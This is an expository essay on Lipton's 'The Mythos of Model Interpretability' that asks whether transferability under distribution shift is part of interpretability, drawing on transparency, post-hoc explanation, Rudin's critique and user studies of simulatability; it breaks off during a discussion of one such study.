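# Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" and whether transferability is part of interpretability

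## Lipton's argument that interpretability is ill-defined

In machine learning, interpretability covers various ways of making a model or its outputs understandable to people. Researchers disagree about what counts. For some, an interpretable model is one simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation. Others apply the word to pictures or sentences that accompany the predictions of a model whose calculations nobody can follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton, then a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the word names several distinct ideas, and that a claim about interpretability means little until its author specifies which one.

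Lipton also collected the reasons people give for wanting interpretable models. One is transferability, the ability of a model to keep working in situations that differ from its training data. Lipton's paper gives no argument that interpretable models have this ability, though it is easy to assume they do because people want them to. To see what such an argument would need, we need some background on how people train and test models.

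### Test scores and distribution shift

Lipton confined the discussion to supervised learning, which was used for most automated decisions at the time. An engineer gathers examples that pair an input with the correct output, such as a CT scan and whether it shows a tumour. A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the correct ones. Because a model could do well on these examples by memorising them, the engineer splits them at random before training, trains the model on one part and measures its error on the other, the test set. A small gap between training error and test error counts as good generalisation.

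Because the split is random, both parts come from the same source, which researchers call a distribution. They call the assumption that all examples are independent draws from one distribution "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). The test score is a good predictor of performance on new data from the same distribution, which are called in-distribution. Data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use.

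Some notation makes plain what the test score leaves out. Write $P$ for the distribution behind the training data and $Q$ for the one the model meets in use. Let $R_P(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ over everything $P$ could produce, and $\hat{R}_P(f)$ its average error on the finite set of training examples. Then

$$R_Q(f)-\hat{R}_P(f)=\big[R_P(f)-\hat{R}_P(f)\big]+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big].$$

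Classical generalisation theory bounds the first bracket, and an engineer can estimate it from a test set. The second bracket is the error that the shift adds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats out-of-distribution error as a "deployment quantity" because it depends on where people use the model and cannot be estimated from examples from $P$ alone.

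Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter that Lipton co-wrote, describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used blood donated by university students for the healthy group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because students and patients differ in age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity and many other ways unrelated to the disease. A random split would have hidden this problem, since the healthy people in the test set would also have been students. The accuracy would not have measured how well the test separated sick older men from healthy ones, which was its purpose.

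The term "out-of-distribution" means only that two distributions differ. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two ways in which they can differ. It distinguishes the features of an input that determine its label from those that merely accompany it, and the latter cause the trouble. For example, an aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour and whether or not it is in the air.

Under diversity shift, the model is tested on inputs from a region absent from its training data, while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. The textbook chapter's example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for tables of numbers, where the output is always $\cos(X_1)\cos(X_2)$, but the training data have a large hole in the middle and all the test points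 lie in that hole.

Under correlation shift, a pattern that predicted the label in training, called a spurious correlation, stops predicting it. In a second toy table from Dimitriadis and colleagues, the output is $\cos(X)$, and an extra column $C$ happens to equal the output in every training row. A model can fit the training data perfectly by copying $C$ and learning nothing about $X$, but it then fails on the test data, where $C$ no longer matches the output.

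Ye and colleagues put numbers on both. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities under training and test conditions, and let $z$ range over the features that do not determine the label. Let $S$ be the set of those features that turn up in only one of the two environments, and $T$ the set that turn up in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

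Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives rare features little weight. A standard benchmark uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour is correlated with the label in training, and the correlation reverses at test time. Suppose half the digits are red in both environments, 90% of red digits have label 1 in training and 10% do in the test data, and these percentages are swapped for green digits. Each colour then contributes $0.5\times(0.8+0.8)=0.8$, and half the total of 1.6 gives a correlation shift of 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both environments.

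No training method can handle every distribution shift. If every cat were relabeled a dog and every dog a cat, while the pictures themselves stayed the same, a classifier could not detect the change from the pictures. Dive into Deep Learning uses this case to show that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one. Ye and colleagues, for instance, assume that the features that determine the label occur in both environments and keep the same relation to it. Anyone who claims that interpretable models transfer better therefore has to say which shift they mean and why interpretability would help under it.

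### One word for several concepts

Lipton first wrote about interpretability in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an April 2015 post on the website KDnuggets. The post argued against the popular view that simple statistical models such as logistic regression are interpretable while neural networks are black boxes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* appeared the next year at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York. Lipton revised the paper in 2017, and two magazines of the Association for Computing Machinery published a further version in 2018, *ACM Queue* in May–June and *Communications of the ACM* in October.

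Lipton observed that authors often claim their models are interpretable, but few say what they mean by it. Lipton saw two possible explanations. Either everyone already agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or there is no definition, in which case claims about the interpretability of various models have what the 2018 version calls a "quasi-scientific character". To decide between these, Lipton looked at the reasons authors gave for wanting interpretability and the technical features they said would provide it. Both varied a great deal, and some conflicted, which makes an unstated consensus unlikely.

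Standards for interpretability conflict most sharply when applied to people. People can explain their decisions afterwards, and some authors call human decision-makers interpretable for that reason, but nobody can trace the steps by which a brain reached a decision. A person is therefore interpretable if the standard is post-hoc explanation (information about a decision that need not show how the system reached it), but not if the standard is transparency (an understanding of how the system works). If the same person can be both interpretable and not interpretable, the word covers at least two concepts.

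Lipton therefore argues that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition." The claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, for example, is true on some definitions and false on others. With a definition fixed, an author who claims transparency can show it directly. An author who offers post-hoc explanations should state what the explanations are for and give evidence that they achieve it.

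One might object that there is a third option, since a word can have a loose common core without an agreed definition, as "health" does, and still be useful. Lipton conceded something like this in a later paper with Jacob Steinhardt, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which classes interpretability among "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack many meanings together. They wrote that such words can serve well in ordinary speech and as statements of aspiration, and that an overarching concept may unite the meanings. The words do harm in technical argument, where researchers can appear to answer each other while discussing different things. The demand for a definition still stands despite this concession, because it concerns technical claims.

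A second weakness is that Lipton relied on a critical reading of some thirty works and did not count how common the problem was. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 more recent explainability papers, from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Lipton asked only for a specific definition, not a formal one, so the 11% figure probably understates how many papers would meet that standard, but the habit of claiming interpretability without defining it has plainly survived.

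### Where the demand comes from

Lipton found a common cause behind the various motives for seeking interpretability. The usual measures of a model require only its predictions and the right answers. If those measures captured everything people cared about, nobody would ask for an interpretation as well, so the request suggests that the people making it have some objective the measures leave out. In the 2018 version, Lipton writes that the demand arises from a mismatch between test-set performance and "the real-world costs in a deployment setting".

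The mismatch can arise because some goals are hard to write as a function that a computer could maximise. A hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but only productivity seems easy to measure. In medical research, the goal may be to find causes, but training only minimises error, which it can do using correlations alone. The mismatch can also arise when the goal is clear but the data are unsuitable. An online shop keeps adding products and its customers' tastes change, so last year's purchases are an imperfect guide to this year's. A model's own decisions can also spoil its data. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a lender who notices that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans and people in trainers default, and starts lending on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords without having become more creditworthy.

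This diagnosis persuasively explains why people want more than a test score, but it does not establish that interpretability would satisfy them. Lipton's first suggestion for future work was instead to develop richer loss functions (the quantities that training minimises) and better performance metrics. For transferability, where the worry is a change of environment, the analogous remedy would be to collect data from the new environment and test the model there, which a team can do with any kind of model.

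### The five desiderata

Lipton called the goals that people attach to interpretability its desiderata. He listed four in the 2016 workshop text, under the heading of motives, and added fairness in the revised versions.

Lipton first considered trust, and doubted that it was a single concept. If trusting a model means being confident that it is accurate, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust without being interpreted. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with something familiar, whether or not the familiarity is useful. Or it might mean confidence that the model will perform well on the real objectives in the real setting, where these differ from training. The 2018 version adds willingness to give up control, which depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If the model makes mistakes only where people do too, handing over control should not be expected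 to make results worse.

Lipton argued that supervised learning finds associations, while researchers hope to learn about causes. A regression might show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer, but associated variables could always share an unobserved cause. Interpretation can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test experimentally.

Transferability concerns situations that a random split of the data cannot represent. It overlaps with trust. In 2016, one of Lipton's examples of a lack of trust was a self-driving car that might not respond properly to unforeseen circumstances, which is also a worry about transferability.

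Informativeness applies when a model advises a person rather than acting on its own. A diagnosis may be more useful to a doctor if the system also retrieves similar past cases. These cases can help even when they don't explain how the model reached its output.

The last reason for wanting interpretability is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts already used predictions of reoffending when deciding whom to release. High accuracy gives little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race, so people ask to see the grounds for them. The 2018 version's introduction also discusses the related wish to contest a decision. For example, someone refused a bank loan may want to know the premise behind the refusal in order to show that it is false.

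### What the transferability passage leaves unsaid

Lipton begins his discussion of transferability with the standard way to judge generalisation, which is to split examples from one distribution at random and measure the gap between training and test performance. He contrasts this with humans, who have "a far richer capacity to generalize" and apply learned skills in unfamiliar situations. He adds that people already use machine learning where this capacity is needed, because environments change on their own or because using a model changes them.

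The paper then gives examples, two in the 2016 version and a third from 2017 on. A pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, "presumably" (a word added in the 2018 version) because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Image classifiers misclassified pictures with changes too small for a person to see. Applicants can raise their credit scores without changing their chance of repaying.

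All three examples describe failure or the danger of it, and none includes an interpretable model that coped with the new situation better than an opaque one. The 2016 passage does not contain the word "interpretability" or any related word. The 2018 passage uses "interpretability" once, in a remark on why a credit-scoring company chose its type of model. Lipton does not sketch how an interpretation could help with transferability, as he does for causality, where it yields a hypothesis to test, and for informativeness, where it gives the doctor a comparable case to consider.

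Interpretability might help with transfer in several ways. A person might read the model, notice a pattern that will not hold in the new setting, and remove it. The restrictions that make a model readable might also happen to keep fragile patterns from forming. Or an explanation might leave the model's errors as they are but help a user see when to disregard the model. Evidence for one of these hypotheses would not be evidence for the others. In the first and third, the benefit depends on what a person knows about the new setting, and the model by itself transfers no better than before.

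Lipton's examples involve different kinds of shift. If the pneumonia model changes how hospitals treat patients with asthma, the link between asthma and survival breaks, which is a correlation shift. Gaming a credit score also causes a correlation shift. The altered images are closer to a diversity shift, since the classifier's training data contained no inputs of that kind. A remedy for one kind of shift may not help with the other. Ye and colleagues found that most of the specialised training methods they tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two.

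Lipton lists transferability among the goals of interpretability, as something people want. The next part of the paper covers the properties of interpretable models, including transparency and post-hoc explanation, but does not include transferability.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026), a paper on medical images, misses this distinction. It cites Lipton for the view that a model is "interpretable if it provides trust, causality, transferability, and informativeness", which turns Lipton's desiderata into a definition. Under that definition, a formula with five coefficients that anyone could work through on paper would stop being interpretable if it predicted poorly at a second hospital. It would also be pointless to investigate whether interpretable models transfer, since a model that did not transfer would not count as interpretable.

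Lipton's discussion of properties mentions unseen data in only one place, under algorithmic transparency, which he uses to mean understanding the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on unseen datasets. In the 2018 version, Lipton suggests that this might give some confidence when a system has to retrain itself automatically on new data. The proof guarantees that retraining will find the best fit to the new examples, but it has no bearing on whether a model fitted to the old examples will predict the new ones.

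Lipton also remarked that humans have none of the forms of transparency he described, and he used humans as his standard for good transfer. He did not connect the two remarks, but together they imply that transparency is not necessary for transfer, at least if human learning is a fair comparison.

### The 2017 follow-up

Lipton's next paper on the subject, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), addresses more directly whether transparency is sufficient. The title of this short piece, written for a symposium on interpretable machine learning, comes from a fictional researcher who insists that doctors will never accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton thought the discomfort was well founded, but objected that "technical solutions have arrived ahead of technical questions." Researchers were building methods before anyone had established what doctors wanted, and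 few had asked them.

Lipton argued that people blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that all supervised learning shares, because the debate grew up alongside deep learning. The main example is that linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones. In an illustration from the 2018 version of the earlier paper, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs. A classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on the test pictures. If the classifier is linear and has "orange" as an input, training gives that input a large weight because it predicts the label in these data. Anyone can read the weight, but reading it doesn't change the predictions, so the classifier will still label a pumpkin a basketball. Someone who knows about pumpkins could remove the input, but the pictures don't contain the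 information needed to make that correction.

Such cases led Lipton to ask more generally whether new models within supervised learning could satisfy a given desideratum or whether the desideratum points to "fundamental limitations of the paradigm". He did not say which was true of transferability. The example of the relabelled cats and dogs suggests that at least part of it is beyond what any model could learn from training data alone.

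In the follow-up, Lipton also returns to whether a linear model is interpretable, and his answer depends on what the word means. The model is interpretable if the word means that it is simple. It may be interpretable if the word means that it can give verbal explanations, with the help of post-hoc techniques. It is "decidedly not" interpretable if the word means that it explains which dynamics in the world its predictions depend on. Lipton added that the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. The third sense has the clearest connection to transfer, because a person who knows what a prediction depends on can judge whether it will still hold somewhere else.

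## Transparency and post-hoc explanation

People who know why they want interpretability still have to decide which property of a model would provide it. Lipton sorted the candidates into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else we can learn from the model, and it may not make the calculation any clearer. Lipton admitted that the distinction is not sharp, since some techniques for studying a trained model try to establish what its parameters mean, which concerns how it works.

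Someone using a transparent model in unfamiliar conditions could check whether the steps of its calculation still make sense there. A post-hoc explanation could suggest what the model relies on, but they would need to know whether the explanation is right before using it.

### Simulatability

The strictest kind of transparency is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Lasso regression trains linear models so that many of the weights are exactly zero, which makes the sum short enough to do by hand. This is why people commonly call sparse linear models more interpretable than dense ones.

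Some models are too large to keep in mind as a whole, even though anyone can follow how they make a single prediction. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input, and each answer determines the next question. A full tree ten questions deep has 1,024 endpoints, but each prediction takes only ten questions. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation.

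"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton thought human capacity is so limited that the vagueness could cover only a few orders of magnitude. So no type of model is simulatable by nature. A linear model with 10,000 inputs requires 10,000 multiplications. A neural network with ten inputs and one layer of three internal nodes requires 33, which a person could finish in a few minutes.

### Decomposability and the flu example

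A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a decision tree might pick out all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. In a linear model, people usually read a weight as the strength of the association between an input and the outcome. Because the inputs must be meaningful, models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable.

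Lipton warned against accepting this notion blindly, because the weights depend on which other inputs the model has. He mentioned that the association between flu and vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. For example, suppose a clinic has records for 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people, and vaccinated mostly the old.

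| | Vaccinated people | Flu cases among them | Unvaccinated people | Flu cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In both age groups the vaccinated catch flu half as often. In the clinic as a whole they catch it more often, because most of them are old and the old are at greater risk. Let $v$ be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be 1 for an old person and 0 for a young one. Ordinary linear regression without age gives

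$$\text{risk}=0.056+0.026\,v,$$

and with age it gives

$$\text{risk}=0.029-0.055\,v+0.135\,a.$$

The weight on vaccination has changed sign, but neither weight is an error. The first model's weight compares all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, while the second model's compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age. "Strength of association" describes both weights, so a reader given only that description could conclude from the first model that the vaccine causes flu.

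The example also bears on transfer. Suppose that next year the clinic vaccinates half of each age group, and the risks in the table stay the same. Flu then affects 5.5% of the vaccinated and 11% of the rest. The model without age still predicts 8.2% and 5.6%, which is the wrong way round. The model with age predicts about 4% and 10% on average, which is imperfect but in the right order. Anyone could work through either formula in seconds, so simulatability cannot explain why the model with age transfers better. It does so because it includes age, the input needed in the new situation.

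### Algorithmic transparency and retraining

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. When a computer fits a linear regression, it looks for the weights that minimise the squared error. Plotted against the weights, this error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, provided that no input is an exact combination of the others. If $X$ is the table of inputs and $y$ the list of outcomes, the lowest point is at

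$$w=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The formula applies to datasets nobody has collected yet, which is what Lipton meant by a guarantee for unseen data. A deep network's error surface has no such simple shape. Lipton wrote that the methods for training these networks were clearly powerful, but that nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

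The guarantee for linear models helps little with transfer, as the flu clinic example shows. If the clinic retrains the model without age on next year's records, the weight on vaccination changes from +0.026 to −0.055. The proof applies to both years, but until the new records came in, the clinic would have been using a weight with the wrong sign.

Lipton had earlier suggested a stronger connection. In the 2015 KDnuggets post, he wrote that someone who understands a learning algorithm might have some idea in advance of how well its models will generalise to unseen examples. Classical generalisation theory offers such results, but they leave out the error that distribution shift adds.

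### Humans transfer without being transparent

Lipton treats humans as the standard for good transfer, but humans lack all three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through a brain's calculations, say what each of its connections represents, or prove that a child's learning will lead to one particular result.

People live through many environments and can try things out to see what happens, whereas a supervised model receives a fixed set of examples. This difference might seem to make humans a poor guide to whether models need transparency. But it attributes human transfer to rich experience, which an opaque machine could in principle have too. Transparency could still help a model whose experience is narrow, since a person who can read the model may know what the data lack. For example, anyone who knows that clinics vaccinate the old first would be suspicious of the +0.026.

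Lipton doubted that the reasons people give for their actions reveal much about how they decided. He wrote that, for all we know, the processes by which humans decide and those by which they explain may be distinct. If so, the reasons people give may not be what lets them apply their skills in new settings.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton described four common approaches to post-hoc explanation. All four start from a finished model, so an engineer can use them without reducing its predictive performance.

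The first is explanation in words. One model makes the decisions and a second produces sentences about them. In a system by Samantha Krening and colleagues, the first model learned to play a game and the second turned its internal state into a description of strategy. The second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had supplied. Nothing in this training rewards the second model for being right about the first, and Lipton noted that its explanations may not describe the first model's decisions faithfully, however plausible they sound. A recommender system by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec links prediction and explanation more closely. It learns to predict a customer's ratings and model the text of product reviews together, using the same hidden quantities for both. The words most typical of each quantity then help explain why a product suits a customer.

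Visualisation is the second approach. A network converts each input into lists of numbers, called representations or activations, at successive layers. The t-SNE technique plots these lists as points in two dimensions so that inputs with similar representations tend to lie close together. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues instead chose internal nodes and repeatedly altered an image to make them respond more strongly. Dog faces appeared throughout the image, probably because the training pictures included so many animals. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi started from random pixels and adjusted them until they produced the same representation as a given photograph. They recovered the photograph in good detail even from the sixth layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, so the detail is still present at that layer, though later layers may ignore it.

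A local explanation covers one prediction instead of the whole model. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. To make one, a computer takes the score $S_c(x)$ that the network gives to class $c$ for an image $x$ and calculates its gradient with respect to the pixels,

$$g_i=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each $g_i$ is the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly and the rest stayed the same. The map shows pixels with large values as bright. In a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights, the same for every input. In a network it can change abruptly. Consider a tiny invented network with two pixels and the score

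$$S(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;3x_1-x_2)+x_2.$$

Let the second pixel be 1. If the first is 0.34, the score is 1.02 and the gradient is $(3,0)$, so the map highlights only the first pixel. If the first is 0.33, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(0,1)$, so the map highlights only the second. A small change in the input has reversed the map while barely changing the score. Lipton made the same point about real networks, where moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

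Other local methods, such as LIME, fit a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. An approximation like this is useful to people who know where it fails, but it can mislead everyone else. Mittelstadt et al. use an example from the researcher Tim Miller to show that a single weight per feature can't express how much a belief depends on that feature. Suppose you believe that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If you learn it has three wings, you will probably assume it lost one. If it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings.

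A local explanation is of limited use for judging transfer because it describes the model near an input the model has already processed, and unfamiliar inputs may lie far from that input.

The fourth approach, explanation by example, reports which past cases the model treats as most similar to the new one. After training, a computer passes every training example $x_i$ through the network and stores the activations of a hidden layer, $h(x_i)$. It does the same for the new input $x$, calculates the distances

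$$d_i=\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert,$$

and returns the $k$ examples with the smallest ones. Suppose the layer has two nodes, and a new scan produces the activations $(0.9, 0.2)$. A stored scan at $(0.8, 0.3)$ is 0.14 away and one at $(0.1, 0.9)$ is 1.06 away, so the doctor sees the first. Because the distance uses the network's own representation, the two scans may look quite unlike each other pixel by pixel. Lipton compared the result to a doctor citing case studies in support of a treatment. The list does not say what makes the cases similar. It also has $k$ entries however strange the new input is, so a user who wants to know whether the model is in unfamiliar territory should look at the distances as well.

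### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton used these distinctions to re-examine the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. He thought the claim was uncontroversial if interpretability means algorithmic transparency, but it fails for simulatability once the linear model has enough inputs.

A deep network can be more decomposable than a linear model. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data that people can understand, such as the hourly readings from a patient's monitor, which are familiar to a doctor. A linear model often needs inputs that engineers have heavily processed to reach comparable accuracy. Lipton cited his own work on hospital records, in which linear models came close to the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by losing decomposability. An engineer may therefore have to choose between understanding how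 a model is trained and understanding its inputs.

Deep networks also have a clear advantage for some post-hoc methods, because they learn rich representations that people can visualise, describe in words or sort into clusters. Lipton granted that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, though he knew of no theoretical reason why this had to be so.

Lipton's argument shows that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. However, networks small enough to work through by hand are rare in practice, and a sparse linear model with a dozen familiar inputs is more transparent than a typical deep network in all three of Lipton's senses. His examples rule out ranking models by type, but an engineer comparing two particular models may still find one plainly more transparent.

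### Explanations that are plausible and wrong

Lipton also warned against embracing post-hoc explanations meant to satisfy people who demand them. If developers select explanations because users like them, they may, deliberately or not, build a system that gives plausible but misleading accounts. Lipton's example of humans already doing this is college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that officials attribute decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality when racial or gender discrimination is at work.

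Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, took this worry much further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to that model, and one could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know in which cases.

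Agreement on outputs is not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two can produce scores that race helps to predict. Rudin objects that ProPublica's model described a pattern in the scores and may have used different inputs from COMPAS. This is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It would matter in a new district where age, criminal history and race are related differently, because ProPublica's model would no longer match COMPAS's scores there.

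Saliency maps can be so incomplete that they are useless. Rudin shows a picture of a Siberian husky with one map of the evidence that it is a husky and another of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same. They show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations that try to reproduce the model's predictions, as ProPublica's did. An explanation that lists similar past cases makes no predictions, so it cannot disagree with the model's. It can still mislead a user who assumes the network grouped two scans because they look alike.

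### The case for models that are transparent by design

Rudin concluded that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. She meant models whose form is constrained to be useful to someone or to match what experts know, for example by limiting their size or requiring risk to rise with a certain input. The constraints depend on the field, so Rudin, like Lipton, denied that one definition of interpretability could serve all purposes.

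Her main example replaces COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Having fewer entries to type also reduces the chance of a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

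A computer found these rules by searching for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f).$$

The first part is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for length. With $\lambda=0.01$, the model gains a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Such searches are hard in general, though this one took less than a minute.

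Lipton warned that demanding transparency could exclude models able to match or surpass humans at complex tasks, so winning doctors' trust today might prevent better care later. Rudin replied that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, at least for tables of meaningful data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more than that. Rudin suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

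*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a reason to expect small trade-offs. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Among many good models, some may well be simple. The paper cites work on credit scoring by Hoadley, who reached high accuracy by combining decision trees with additive models.

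Independent results partly support this. In 2022 Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained four types of interpretable model and three black boxes to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. The best interpretable model and the best black box differed in accuracy by only one percentage point on each task. The gap was wider among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, which are the ones that matter if inspectors can visit only a quarter of them. There the best black box had a precision of 85% and the best interpretable model 78%.

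All of these comparisons use test data from the same source as the training data. Because of the Rashomon effect, models that agree on that data may rely on different inputs and fail in different places when the source changes. A simple model with the same test score as a black box might therefore transfer better or worse. Its advantage is that people can see which inputs it relies on before using it elsewhere.

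Other researchers doubt that models designed for interpretability are as interpretable as their designers claim. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that often only part of such a model is readable. For example, some networks answer a question by assembling a small program, such as one that finds all the numbers in a text, filters them and picks the largest. Anyone can read the program, but each step is a neural network that may not do what its name suggests.

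*No silver bullet* raises a problem that affects even models a person can read from end to end. People naturally explain a decision tree's output by listing the answers along the path, but this list can include conditions that made no difference. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a job and savings, or both a house and a guarantor, and its tree asks about job and savings first. An applicant with a job, no savings, a house and a guarantor gets a loan. The path lists all four facts, including the lack of savings, although the house and the guarantor were enough. The paper proposes computing a minimal set of reasons instead, which can be done quickly for trees.

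Rudin's evidence came mostly from small models, and for years the approach seemed infeasible for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, built by the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of parts, many of them tied to a library of over 33,000 concepts that people can understand. Each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the parts' contributions, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In Lipton's terms, it has considerable decomposability in its last step but no simulatability, since an ordinary network of billions of parameters still determines how active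 each concept is.

### Which models people can simulate

Researchers can test whether people can work through a model. Lage, Chen and colleagues did so in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), using decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described what aliens like to eat or which drugs suit them, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For example, if an alien was calm, or was nodding while it was sunny, one rule recommended either spices or vegetables with grains. Participants had to work out the model's recommendation (simulation), check a suggested one (verification), or decide whether replacing one fact about the alien would change whether a suggestion was right (a counterfactual question).

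The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no long breaks. Each newly introduced concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. An extra line added about one second, and an extra term in a rule's output added about two. Repeating the same terms in more rules had no significant effect. The researchers had expected that naming a recurring combination would save time, as they explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), but it made people 8 to 13 seconds slower.

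People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they got more of the counterfactual ones wrong. Counterfactual questions come closest to what someone needs when a model is used in a changed situation. Since over half of the recruits had already dropped out, the figures probably overstate how well the general public would do, though trained specialists might do better.

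In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 workshop paper, Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run decision trees, logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability) and neural networks with three hidden nodes. A worksheet led people through the arithmetic for the regressions and neural networks. Participants then had to give the output for a slightly changed input without going through the worksheet again. Guessing would be right half the time on either question. The percentages are shares of the 930 respondents the researchers counted.

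| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The study found no evidence that logistic regression is easier to simulate than the network on the original input. This fits Lipton's view that a compact network can be as simulatable as a linear model. On the changed input, people did better with logistic regression. Those using the network could carry out its calculation but did no better than chance at predicting how the change would affect its result.

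Bell and colleagues tested a looser criterion, whether people understand what a model does. They ran two studies of 168 people each, one with school staff and the other with people working in property. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black box, with or without a post-hoc explanation of how each input contributed. Participants had to predict the model's output for a pupil or house and name the input that mattered most to the model overall.

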